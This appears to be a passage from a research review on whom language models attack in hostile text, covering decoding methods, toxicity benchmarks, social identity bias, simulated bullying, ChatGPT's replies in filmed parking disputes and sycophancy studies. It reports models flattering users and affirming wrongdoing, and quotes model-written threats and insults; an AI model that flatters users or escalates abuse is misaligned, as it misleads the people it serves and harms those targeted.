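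They also report that GPT-2's output was more toxic than its training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the training data averaged 0.133, while stories generated with top-k sampling averaged about 0.21. The model may have amplified the toxicity in its training data, but stories about murders or wars would probably score higher than ordinary web pages even if people had written them. A fair test would compare the model's stories with human stories written from the same prompts.

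Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) found in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* that studies of bias can reach contradictory conclusions because they choose different sampling settings, prompts or measures. Newer results also disagree on the effect of temperature. In a test of bias in Nepali society, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature went from 0 to 1, but bias in the models' own completions did not rise steadily. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found no clear pattern across temperatures. Its researchers sampled three answers to each question and kept the most common one, which would cancel some of the randomness that a higher temperature adds.

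### Models that behave like samplers

Decoders that sample from a model's probabilities should preserve the proportions in its training data better than decoders that look for the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain this in *Data Feedback Loops* using pictures of healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the training pictures are labelled "nurse" and a new picture doesn't show which job the person has, a model that gives its best guess will always choose "nurse", while a model that samples will choose it two thirds of the time.

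They were interested in what happens when later models train on earlier models' output. Suppose each round adds $m$ new human examples and $k$ examples from the latest model. If every model stays within $\delta$ of the proportion in its own training data, the total drift can never exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With four model examples for every human one, the drift can be up to five times $\delta$. In the first invented example, nucleus sampling raised the personal share of attacks from 50% to 60%, an error of 10 points. Five times that is 50 points, enough for attacks on groups to disappear. The formula gives only an upper limit on the drift, but it shows how a small preference for "you" could grow if models learn from one another's replies.

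Researchers tested the idea on text by training a small GPT-2 on sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They then ran 13 rounds of feedback in which the model generated 80% of the new examples. They compared nucleus sampling at 0.9 with a beam search that kept ten partial replies.

| | Toxic texts, first model | Toxic texts, last model | Quotation marks per text, first model | Quotation marks per text, last model |
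|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The repetitive texts tended to be full of quotation marks, so quotation marks served as a rough measure of repetition. Nucleus sampling was much more stable on this measure and somewhat more stable on toxicity. This result supports Taori and Hashimoto's argument. Beam search made this model less toxic, which is evidence against any general claim that decoding makes models more hostile.

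With nucleus sampling, toxicity stayed stable but below its level in the original human text, about 23% of which was toxic. The model lost more than a third of that toxicity in the first round and never recovered it. Both decoders started at 14.5%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the model's probabilities rather than the choice of decoder.

A model that always gives its best guess can also preserve proportions if it can tell cases apart. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In a harder task, on activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women. Always choosing the most likely word should likewise distort targets most when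 a model can't tell from the thread whom people would attack.

### Sampling in newer models

GPT-2 and DialoGPT spread their probability over many possible words. Partly because of post-training, newer models often concentrate it on a few, which leaves the decoder less to choose from. If a model gives "you" a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling at 0.9 will always write "you", and pure sampling will do so 19 times out of 20.

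*B-score* (2025) gives an example using numbers instead of insults. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit, it always answered 7 at a temperature of 0. At 1.5, the highest temperature they tried, it still answered 7 about 40% of the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure when models were asked to draw numbers from a bell curve. Varying temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling within reasonable ranges did not fix it.

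The recommended settings in that study for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, were a temperature of 0.6, $k = 20$ and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. Applied in that order to the first invented example, these moderate-looking settings would remove every group name, and so a whole kind of target. After the first two steps, "you" and the four harmless words would hold about 97% of the remaining probability, enough to reach the nucleus threshold before any group name was included.

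The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 language models. At each step, a few words held most of the probability, and the rest was spread over a long tail of suitable and unsuitable words. Raising the temperature moved probability into the tail, but much of it went to unsuitable words. Cutting off the tail removed suitable words along with unsuitable ones.

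One of their tasks closely resembles choosing among group names. They asked a Llama model from Meta to name a random US state, a question with 50 equally good answers. An experimental decoder with access to the number of valid words at each step could name the states evenly and without mistakes. Ordinary top-k and nucleus sampling could not, even though the model's ranking included every state, because they could not identify where the valid names ended. Ordinary sampling could likewise underproduce insults to little-mentioned groups.

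Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that nucleus sampling produced open-ended writing as varied as sampling without a cutoff. Both scored 0.25 for variety of meaning when they tuned the settings and required at least 80% of the text to be valid. Top-k sampling scored 0.33. *p-less Sampling* (2025) also found little difference between sampling methods on a set of science questions, where variety scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.64 at temperatures up to 1.

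Another method, min-p, discards words whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the top word's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff in the first example would be 0.015 (5% of 0.30), which would remove all 30 group names. Min-p's inventors said it gave better and more varied text than older methods. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer and Kazdan, 2025) reanalysed their data and concluded that the evidence did not support this claim.

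These studies suggest that the choice between common samplers matters less for new models than it did for GPT-2, at least at ordinary temperatures. But they mostly measure variety, and replies that insult dozens of groups can be as varied as replies that insult individuals in dozens of ways.

### How much decoding could explain in 2021

Baheti and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 for both DialoGPT and GPT-3. At a temperature of 1, this is the mildest distortion in the first example, where it raises the personal share of attacks from 50% to 60%. In threads that had already named a group, the personal share should fall instead, as in the second example.

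The effect could build up over a reply, because nucleus sampling restricts the choice of every word. If the nucleus held exactly 90% of the probability each time, a nine-word reply drawn by pure sampling would have a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of using only words from the nucleus. The real chance is higher, since the nucleus holds much more than 90% when one word is nearly certain. Insults to groups would become rarer relative to personal insults only if they needed more unusual words.

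The replies show little sign of a severe loss of variety. In the second experiment, Baheti and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number. DialoGPT scored 0.858 and Reddit users scored 0.879. Shorter replies tend to score higher, which favours DialoGPT, but GPT-3 still scored 0.788 with replies nearly twice as long as people's. Blender, which used a beam search with ten beams, scored only 0.523. Its training towards politeness may have contributed to the repetition, and Baheti and colleagues did not count the targets of its replies.

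Decoding might also help explain why women stayed near the top of the models' targets while feminists and religious people dropped. "Women" is a common word that a cutoff would usually keep, while hostility towards religious people is spread across many names. But the threads may just have mentioned women more often.

None of these studies both varied the decoder and counted attacks on individuals and groups. Sheng and colleagues came closest by testing a decoding constraint on DialoGPT, but they counted only attacks on the post's author. A direct test would be fairly easy because it requires no new training. Researchers could have DialoGPT answer the ToxiChat threads using pure sampling, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and greedy decoding, then have annotators label the targets without knowing which decoder produced each reply. If pure sampling favoured individuals as much as nucleus sampling did,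 the nucleus cutoff could not be the cause.

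## Tests of how closely models copy human hostility

Later studies have compared many more models with people than the Reddit study did. Most measure how hostile the generated text is, not whom it attacks, so they provide only indirect evidence about targets.

### Matching the tone of a prompt

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind reported that text generated without a prompt by Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, was slightly less toxic than the model's training data. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2, but they gave it the openings of stories to continue. Tests of other early models in *RealToxicityPrompts* also suggest that unprompted toxicity comes from the training data. GPT-1, which was trained on especially toxic text, needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce highly toxic text.

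When DeepMind researchers had models of different sizes continue sentences from the web, more toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Larger models matched the opening's toxicity more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in newer models such as Llama 3.1, though it is weaker after explicit fine-tuning.

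A model can match the tone of a thread without attacking the same target. After the complaint about cyclists, an insult to cyclists ("Half of them can't read, full stop") and an insult to the person complaining ("You sound like a terrible driver") might well get the same toxicity score. When DeepMind tested Gopher with a prompt describing a respectful and polite conversational partner, larger models were no longer more toxic than smaller ones. Other researchers still got the prompted Gopher to produce both kinds of hostility, reciting discriminatory jokes and insulting the user.

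DeepMind scored toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that closes at the end of 2026. Language models are likely to take over much of this work, but Claude Haiku mistakes "you" for toxicity, and Yue and Vance found the same bias in all seven models they tested. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as human raters did, its false-alarm rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with at least four second-person words as for comments with none.

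### Imitating real users on three platforms

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models imitate particular social media users. They collected 20 real replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of the Reddit community r/politics, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Each model received the message the person had answered and wrote its own one-sentence reply at a temperature of 0.8.

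The nine models are open-weight and come from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth is a version of Llama with 70 billion. All nine are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those systems.

In the first round, the prompt included a description of the user's interests and style, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The team then compared the models with people in three ways.

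The first was a detection test. The team trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on equal numbers of human and generated messages. They then tested it on messages it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so accuracy close to 50% would mean the classifier couldn't distinguish generated messages from human ones. The team trained it three times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

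The second was a measure of whether the model had said roughly what the person said. A program turned each reply into an embedding and computed the cosine similarity between the human reply $h$ and the model's reply $m$ to the same message:

$$\operatorname{sim}(h, m) = \frac{h \cdot m}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 for replies that mean nearly the same thing and about 0 for unrelated ones.

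Finally, the team looked for the features that distinguished the models' text from human text. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as word count, emoji, sentiment and a toxicity score. They also used Empath, a program that counts words in 194 categories, including aggression, affection and politics.

### What gave the models away

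The detection classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. X was the easiest platform to imitate. The models' replies were only loosely similar in meaning to the human ones, with median similarity scores from about 0.2 on X to 0.3 on Bluesky. Low similarity isn't necessarily a failure, since two people answering the same post may also have little in common. The team did not measure how similar two human replies would be.

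Toxicity was among the features that best separated people from nearly all of the models on all three platforms. Pagan and colleagues do not report whether the models were more or less toxic than people. The feature ranking doesn't show this either, because a decision tree can use a toxicity score equally well whether people or models score higher. The models trained to be polite assistants were probably less toxic than people, but this is a guess.

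The word categories have the same limitation. On Reddit, models and people differed notably in their use of words related to aggression, power and politics, but the study does not report which used more of each. A count of aggressive words would also not distinguish between attacks on a senator, on Republicans and on the last commenter.

Some of the gap in toxicity may come from the task, because the models had to write one sentence while people could write as much as they liked. Word count was one of the most useful features on Reddit and Bluesky.

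Base models were harder to detect than models tuned to follow instructions. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because the team tested a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the smaller Llama versions. If post-training makes replies less human-like, a study of assistants may find a different shift in targets from the one in DialoGPT and GPT-3, which had no such training.

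Post-training may also change how simulated quarrels develop. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, simulated discussions between assistants often end in consensus instead of the conflict common on social media. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose accounts are run by language models and found that toxic accounts tended only weakly to follow other toxic accounts. The network scored 0.064 on a scale from 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (complete separation), compared with 0.125 for a human network. If people insult outsiders partly to please like-minded readers, accounts with fewer like-minded followers might do it less, but the study did not measure who the toxicity was aimed at.

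### Making the replies more human

Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the models harder to detect. They started with a plain request for a short reply and added one thing at a time.

| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2 to 6 points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Fell by about 2 to 10 points |
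| Fine-tuning on the training replies | Mixed |

Fine-tuning helped some instruction-tuned models avoid detection but often made base models easier to detect. The effect on base models is surprising because fine-tuning trained them on the kind of text they were supposed to imitate. They may already have been close to the style of social media, with further training mainly adding quirks.

The team also had each model write 20 replies to every message. When they picked the reply that a classifier scored as most human, detection accuracy usually fell by another 5 to 10 percentage points. After all these efforts, the detection classifier was still right about 70% to 80% of the time.

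Toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit after the team improved the prompts, and ranked among the top three. This suggests that hostility was harder to correct than formatting. The gap in toxicity did not necessarily grow, because importance is relative and toxicity would rise in the ranking if the models only got better at hashtags and emoji.

The improved prompts made the replies sound more human but less like what the person had actually written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Choosing the closest of the 20 replies to the real one raised it to 0.36, so the models could often produce a reply closer to the human one than their usual output. Similarly, if a person joined in an attack on a group, one of the 20 replies might have done so too, even if most did not. The similarity score can't be used to check this, because replies with different targets,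 such as "cyclists can't read" and "you can't read", can share most of their words.

The results are also relevant to the 2021 study, in which GPT-3 had to reply as a user with no history or loyalties. Describing a person's interests did little to make replies more human, but providing the person's own words helped more. A person's past replies show whom they usually insult and whose side they take, so they may also help a model choose human-like targets.

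This could be checked with the same method. Every generated reply is paired with a human reply to the same message, which removes one of the main problems with the ToxiChat comparison. The Reddit part alone has 9,840 human replies. If 5% of them were hostile, annotators would have about 490 human attacks to sort by target, and they could sort each model's hostile replies the same way.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

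Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested hostility towards groups more directly. They prompted 77 language models with "We are" and "They are" and collected 1,000 completions of each prompt from every model. A classifier then marked each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

The team called a tendency to be positive about "we" ingroup solidarity and a tendency to be negative about "they" outgroup hostility. They estimated the second with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a sentence is negative:

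$$\log \frac{P(\text{negative})}{1 - P(\text{negative})} = \alpha + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 V + \beta_3 L$$

Here $T$ is 1 for a "They are" sentence and 0 for a "We are" sentence. $V$ and $L$ adjust for vocabulary variety and length. The odds of a negative sentence are $e^{\beta_1}$ times as high after "They are" as after "We are".

For a human baseline, the team took sentences with the same two openings from four large collections of web text used to train language models. This comes closer to comparing model output with training data than the Reddit study did. One collection, for example, is a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

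| Source of sentences | Rise in odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Rise in odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models given only the two words | 93% | 115% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |
| Language models in real chats | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real chats | 86% | 158% |

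These percentages compare odds, so they can look larger than the differences in the share of sentences that are negative. If 20% of "We are" sentences were negative, 70% higher odds would mean that about 30% of "They are" sentences were negative, and 115% higher odds would mean about 35%.

On average, the models were somewhat more hostile to "they" than the kind of text they were trained on. Part of the difference comes from nine models whose results were so extreme that Hu and colleagues plotted them separately. The team found that 42 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average, though with 2,000 sentences per model, the test could have missed small differences.

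Of the 56 models, 50 showed outgroup hostility, including GPT-3 and every tested version of GPT-2, the model from which Microsoft made DialoGPT. The format is therefore more likely to explain the shift on Reddit than an inability to be hostile towards groups. The prompt "They are" supplies a pronoun, whereas a model answering a Reddit comment has to generate its own and can easily address the comment's author as "you".

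The completions differ greatly from the insults in a Reddit thread, however. A model can produce a complaint about "they" without identifying the group, but a reply that joins in an attack on cyclists has to follow the conversation. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 240 specific social groups, which is closer to the problem of choosing a target. Negative sentiment also isn't always hostile. The classifier marked "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience" as negative and would presumably do the same with "They are starving".

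The team also discarded sentences that had fewer than five words or shared a five-word sequence with another sentence. "They are idiots" would have been too short to count. These rules applied equally to text by people and models, but they excluded some of the most common insults from the test.

### Partisan tweets and instruction tuning

Training models on partisan tweets changed their hostility much more than the original models had differed from people. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of each model from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. All the copies became much more hostile to "they", even those of the BLOOMZ models, which had shown no such hostility before. The smallest GPT-2 originally completed "They are" with a remark about people who worried about their parents. The Republican copy's completion mentioned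 "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic copy's described somebody as "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

The team then retrained that GPT-2 after removing sentences that praised "we" or criticized "they". Removing half of either kind made little difference. Removing all of either kind helped more, and removing all of both brought hostility and solidarity back to about the original model's level or lower. This suggests that a filter has to be thorough to change how a model treats groups. However, the team filtered only the tweets used for extra training, and filtering the much larger data a model first learns from might have a different effect.

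This complements the experiment by Sheng and colleagues, in which the Twitter replies DialoGPT was trained on changed how often it attacked the people it was answering. Training data affects hostility towards both groups and addressees, but neither team measured both in the same model. A follow-up experiment could remove only the hostile "they" sentences from the training data and test whether insults to the addressee also become rarer. If they didn't, the filter would have left a larger share of the model's hostility aimed at the addressee.

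Models tuned to follow instructions were less hostile to "they" than base models of the same family, but not significantly less positive about "we". Models also tuned on preferences, such as human ratings of their answers, tended to be both less hostile to "they" and less positive about "we". This second result is less certain because the preference-tuned models received a different prompt, which asked for a sentence and included a random piece of web text as context. The prompt could matter a good deal, since among the few models that could handle both prompts, one of Google's became more hostile with the longer one and two others became less hostile.

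In real chats with assistants, users' sentences were considerably more hostile to "they" than the models' were. These chats, unlike the completions, have an addressee, but a user who types "They are" is usually writing about somebody outside the chat. Hu and colleagues did not count sentences beginning "You are", so their data can't show how hostility was divided between the other party in the chat and everyone else.

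### Bullying written by people and by models

The closest recent comparison of targets is *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), which compares bullying conversations acted out by teenagers with ones written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The teenagers played the victim, the bully and supporters of each in ten WhatsApp conversations totalling 2,192 messages. Each model wrote 40 conversations based on the same four scenarios. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to watch him dance ballet.

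The models' bullies said "you" less than human bullies did, and every other role also said it less than its human counterpart. If models generally favoured personal attacks, we might expect their bullies to say it more.

| Share of words that are second-person pronouns | Bullies | Bullies' supporters | Victim's supporters | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 7.5% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
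| Grok-2 | 4.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Kazemi and colleagues emphasize that the models broadly preserved the pattern across roles, with bullies saying "you" more than victims, but the overall drop in "you" matters more here. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) reports a similar difference. People who tried to calm online quarrels used "you" more than language models did, and the models tended to use neutral or collective pronouns instead.

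The kinds of insult also differed. General insults made up 42% of the teenagers' bullying and sexist insults 8%, and there were no racist insults. General insults were also the largest category for all three models, but Grok and Llama overrepresented sexist insults and attacks on the victim's relatives, and Grok added racist insults. GPT-4o came closest to the human mix, but it toned down the bullying so much that human judges found none in a third of its excerpts.

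Grok and Llama therefore drew on group identity more than the teenagers did. The type of an insult is different from its target, however, so this may only appear to reverse the 2021 result. Telling a boy that ballet is for girls refers to a group, and insulting his mother refers to an absent person, but both insults target the boy. The scenarios also specified the victim, so neither the teenagers nor the models had much freedom to choose one.

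The scenarios don't explain the extra sexism. The ballet story, the most likely of the four to attract sexist remarks, accounted for 49% of the teenagers' messages but only about 40% of Grok's and Llama's. The labels might explain some of it, because experts labelled the teenagers' messages and GPT-4o labelled the models'. The team checked GPT-4o's labels against human ones and judged them high quality, but even a modest difference in what counted as sexist could change the size of such a small category.

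Ten human conversations are also a narrow baseline, since one group of friends with a favourite insult could noticeably affect the totals. The teenagers were writing to other people, whereas each model scripted all eleven characters after being told to make them bully someone. When a model refused, the team repeated the request until it complied. This difference in setup may be why the models' pronouns differ from those one would expect in a reply to a real person.

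Larger collections of generated abuse are even less suited to the question. *PersonaHate* (2026) used eight language models and 2,285 invented personas to generate hate speech about 34 identity groups, for training and testing detection programs. The researchers assigned a group in every prompt, so the proportions in the collection reflect their choices and not whom the models would have attacked if no group had been assigned.

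## ChatGPT in filmed parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, used five filmed arguments over parking. The arguments were real, whereas language models wrote every part of the quarrel in the bullying experiment. They gave ChatGPT the arguments one turn at a time and asked for a reply at each point. A person had also replied at each point, so the study compares people and a model in the same positions, which the ToxiChat study could not do.

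The arguments come from YouTube clips whose uploaders had labelled them as rude or nasty. In one, a woman drives the wrong way round a car park. In another, a couple without children park in a space reserved for families. The researchers gave ChatGPT the latest human turn, everything said before it and a description of the setting, then asked for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another and an explanation of each reply. At some points ChatGPT's output included a request to confirm that the material was for academic work.

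This request asks for a line for somebody in a dispute and specifies whom the line should address, so ChatGPT had little occasion to attack anyone else. Nobody in the test insulted ChatGPT, and the user who read its insults was a linguist who had asked for them. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, therefore goes well beyond the test when it claims that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

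### Matching an insult with an insult

In 2021, Culpeper and Tantucci proposed that people feel pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive or expect. They compare this to keeping accounts. A polite request creates a credit, which the other person can balance by complying politely, while an insult creates a debit, which the other person can settle by answering "you stupid idiot" with "no, you stupid idiot".

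The pressure to reciprocate is mainly moral, and people can resist it. Someone who pointedly stays calm is claiming the moral high ground, which only works if everyone expected an insult in return. A powerful person may also feel free not to return a subordinate's politeness.

People who return an insult usually aim it at the person who insulted them, so a model that learnt to match impoliteness would tend to produce personal attacks in quarrels.

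### How the researchers scored a turn

Tantucci and Culpeper gave each turn a score based on features they could count:

$$\text{score} = 2F + W + Y + L$$

$F$ is the number of stock impolite phrases, such as threats of the form "do that again and I'll ...". $W$ is the number of impolite or negative words. $Y$ is 1 if the turn contains "you", not counting uses that mean people in general. $L$ is the turn's length in words, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

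Leaving length aside, "idiot" scores 3 because it is an impolite word and is also a stock insult on its own. Adding a swear word raises the score to 4, and putting "you" in front raises it to 5. The researchers give "you" a point because it clearly aims the insult at the addressee.

The paper works through four turns from the argument with the woman driving the wrong way. The totals in the table come from the paper, and two differ from the sum of their parts by 0.1 because of rounding.

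| Turn | $2F$ | $W$ | $Y$ | $L$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man filming threatens to have the driver arrested | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| The driver swears at him for taking pictures | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| He answers "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| A passer-by tells the driver her mouth is disgusting | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 9.5 |

The impoliteness formula adds a point for "you", so the same insult scores one point less if the speaker says it about an absent driver. A model could therefore lower its score by changing its targets without becoming less hostile. The formula also doesn't distinguish between one person and a group. In another dispute, a man tells a driver he is fed up with "you" taking up the spaces, with a plural obscenity after "you". He is attacking a whole class of drivers as well as the one in front of him, but "you" still adds one point.

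In these examples, about six extra words add as much to the score as a "you", so a long complaint can score higher than a short insult. The formula does not count sarcasm or insinuation, which the researchers recorded separately as "implicational impoliteness".

### What ChatGPT wrote

A network diagram represents each dispute. Each turn is a shape, and higher-scoring turns have larger shapes. An arrow runs from each reply to the turn it answers, and a dashed arrow marks an implied insult. ChatGPT's networks had smaller shapes and many more dashed arrows than the human ones. Regressions on the same data measured both differences.

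| Estimate | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns containing an implied insult | 27% | 9% |

The average scores differ by 0.53, with a 95% credible interval from 0.08 to 0.97. So ChatGPT was very probably milder than people by this measure, but the gap could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

In one filmed dispute, a driver threatened to smash a man's glasses into his face, and the man swore at him. ChatGPT's reply for the man was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" When asked to explain, ChatGPT said the sarcasm mocked the driver without escalating and invited "third-party disapproval". Because ChatGPT generated this explanation afterwards, it is weak evidence of what produced the reply, even though it sounds like audience design.

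The lines ChatGPT wrote were sometimes ruder than the ones they replaced. A woman joined this dispute by saying "Excuse me" and asking the man to please move. ChatGPT instead had her say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." In its explanation, it described her as a bystander trying to calm things down.

Tantucci and Culpeper think ChatGPT used sarcasm to retaliate without openly breaking its rules against abuse. They also suggest that implied insults are rare in face-to-face disputes because people in a heated argument fall back on ready-made insults, which take less thought than sarcasm. ChatGPT learnt largely from written text, so the difference between writing and speech may also explain some of the gap between 27% and 9%. Written quarrels would have been a useful second baseline.

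The scoring doesn't count sarcasm, so it may also make ChatGPT seem gentler than it was. A small earlier study by Culpeper suggested that, other things being equal, people find unconventional insults more impolite than conventional ones.

The evidence that ChatGPT matched impoliteness from turn to turn is weaker than it appears. The researchers found no clear difference in reciprocity between ChatGPT and people (0.10, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65), and concluded that both normally matched the turn they were answering. Reciprocity appears to be the gap between a reply's score and the score of the turn before it. Such gaps can average zero even if no reply matches, as in a dispute with scores of 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, where the gaps are +4, −4, +4 and −4. A better test would be whether ruder turns received ruder replies.

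### Ruder as the argument went on

ChatGPT's score rose by an estimated 0.08 points per turn (interval 0.01 to 0.14). Over 15 turns, that would add about 1.2 points, though the total could be anywhere from 0.15 to 2.1. As the disputes went on, ChatGPT produced lines aimed at the addressee, such as "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car".

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override a model's safeguards. However, the only predictor in their regression is the turn number. People in these disputes also became ruder over time, so ChatGPT was answering ruder remarks in later turns. A model that responded only to the last remark could show the same rise in rudeness. To separate the two explanations, researchers could place the same insult early in one transcript and late in another.

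Research on other models suggests that a reply depends heavily on the last remark. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three models that separates their usual assistant character from other roles. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The conversations were about coding, writing, emotional problems and philosophy, and the test was not about hostility.

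The sample is also small, with five disputes and only 66 groups in the regressions, which group replies by the turn they answer. All five disputes are about parking, and in each one people were already attacking the person in front of them. The study can therefore show how harshly ChatGPT attacked an addressee it was given, but not whom it would have chosen to attack.

OpenAI told Euronews that the researchers had used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and made its models more reliable in long conversations (Desmarais, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*). This is a good reason not to apply the figures to current models, although OpenAI did not report repeating the test on a newer one.

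### Post-training and the person being addressed

ChatGPT's relative mildness is the kind of result post-training is meant to produce. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies with high predicted rewards, while penalizing it for moving too far from the model they started with. Ideally, this gives each reply $r$ to a context $c$ the probability

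$$q(r \mid c) \propto p(r \mid c)\, e^{R(r,c)/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the starting model's probability, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to the starting model. This kind of post-training makes a badly rated reply less likely but not impossible.

Raters often judge from the addressee's position. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human choices. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, workers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies to their own messages. Raters would therefore take an insult to the addressee as aimed at them, but they might welcome one aimed at someone absent, such as their landlord.

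Suppose a base model in a calm conversation replies civilly 90% of the time, insults the addressee 5% of the time and insults an absent group 5% of the time. Post-training divides the weight of insults to the addressee by 100 and the weight of insults to absent groups by 20. Then 0.06% of replies insult the addressee and 0.28% insult an absent group. Both kinds of insult have nearly disappeared, but the addressee's share of them has fallen from half to a sixth.

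The two penalties are invented, and none of these studies measured how raters score insults to different targets. If raters penalize insults to the addressee more than insults to groups, assistants' dialogue should differ from human text in the opposite direction from that of DialoGPT and GPT-3.

The parking study is an awkward test of this protection because ChatGPT's lines are addressed to an angry driver, but its reply as a whole goes to the researcher. A rater in the researcher's position might prefer a convincing insult, since that is what the researcher asked for. Under the OpenAI guidelines that Tantucci and Culpeper quote, the assistant should show warmth towards the user, and ChatGPT could do that while writing a threat addressed to somebody else. Tantucci and Culpeper also cite an experiment by Quan and Chen (2025) in which the user was impolite to ChatGPT directly, and it became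 less engaged instead of being rude in return.

### Flattery and absent people

Flattery of users is much better documented than hostility towards them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since The Decoder reports that the study's chart shows people affirming the user 39% of the time and the models 38 to 55 percentage points more.

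*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, includes posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average, with a range from 18% to 65%.

In a conflict between two people, clearing the user often means blaming someone who isn't there. An assistant could therefore be harsher than Reddit users towards absent people and gentler towards the user. A single total for remarks aimed at individuals would hide this shift because it would include both groups. These tests counted approval of the user but not hostile remarks about the other person, so the shift in blame is still a guess.

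People may encourage flattery because they enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, reports an experiment with live conversations. Participants who talked to a flattering model rated its answers more highly, were more inclined to use it again, felt surer they were in the right, and were less willing to repair the relationship.

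Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in the data used for post-training. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made unjustified claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

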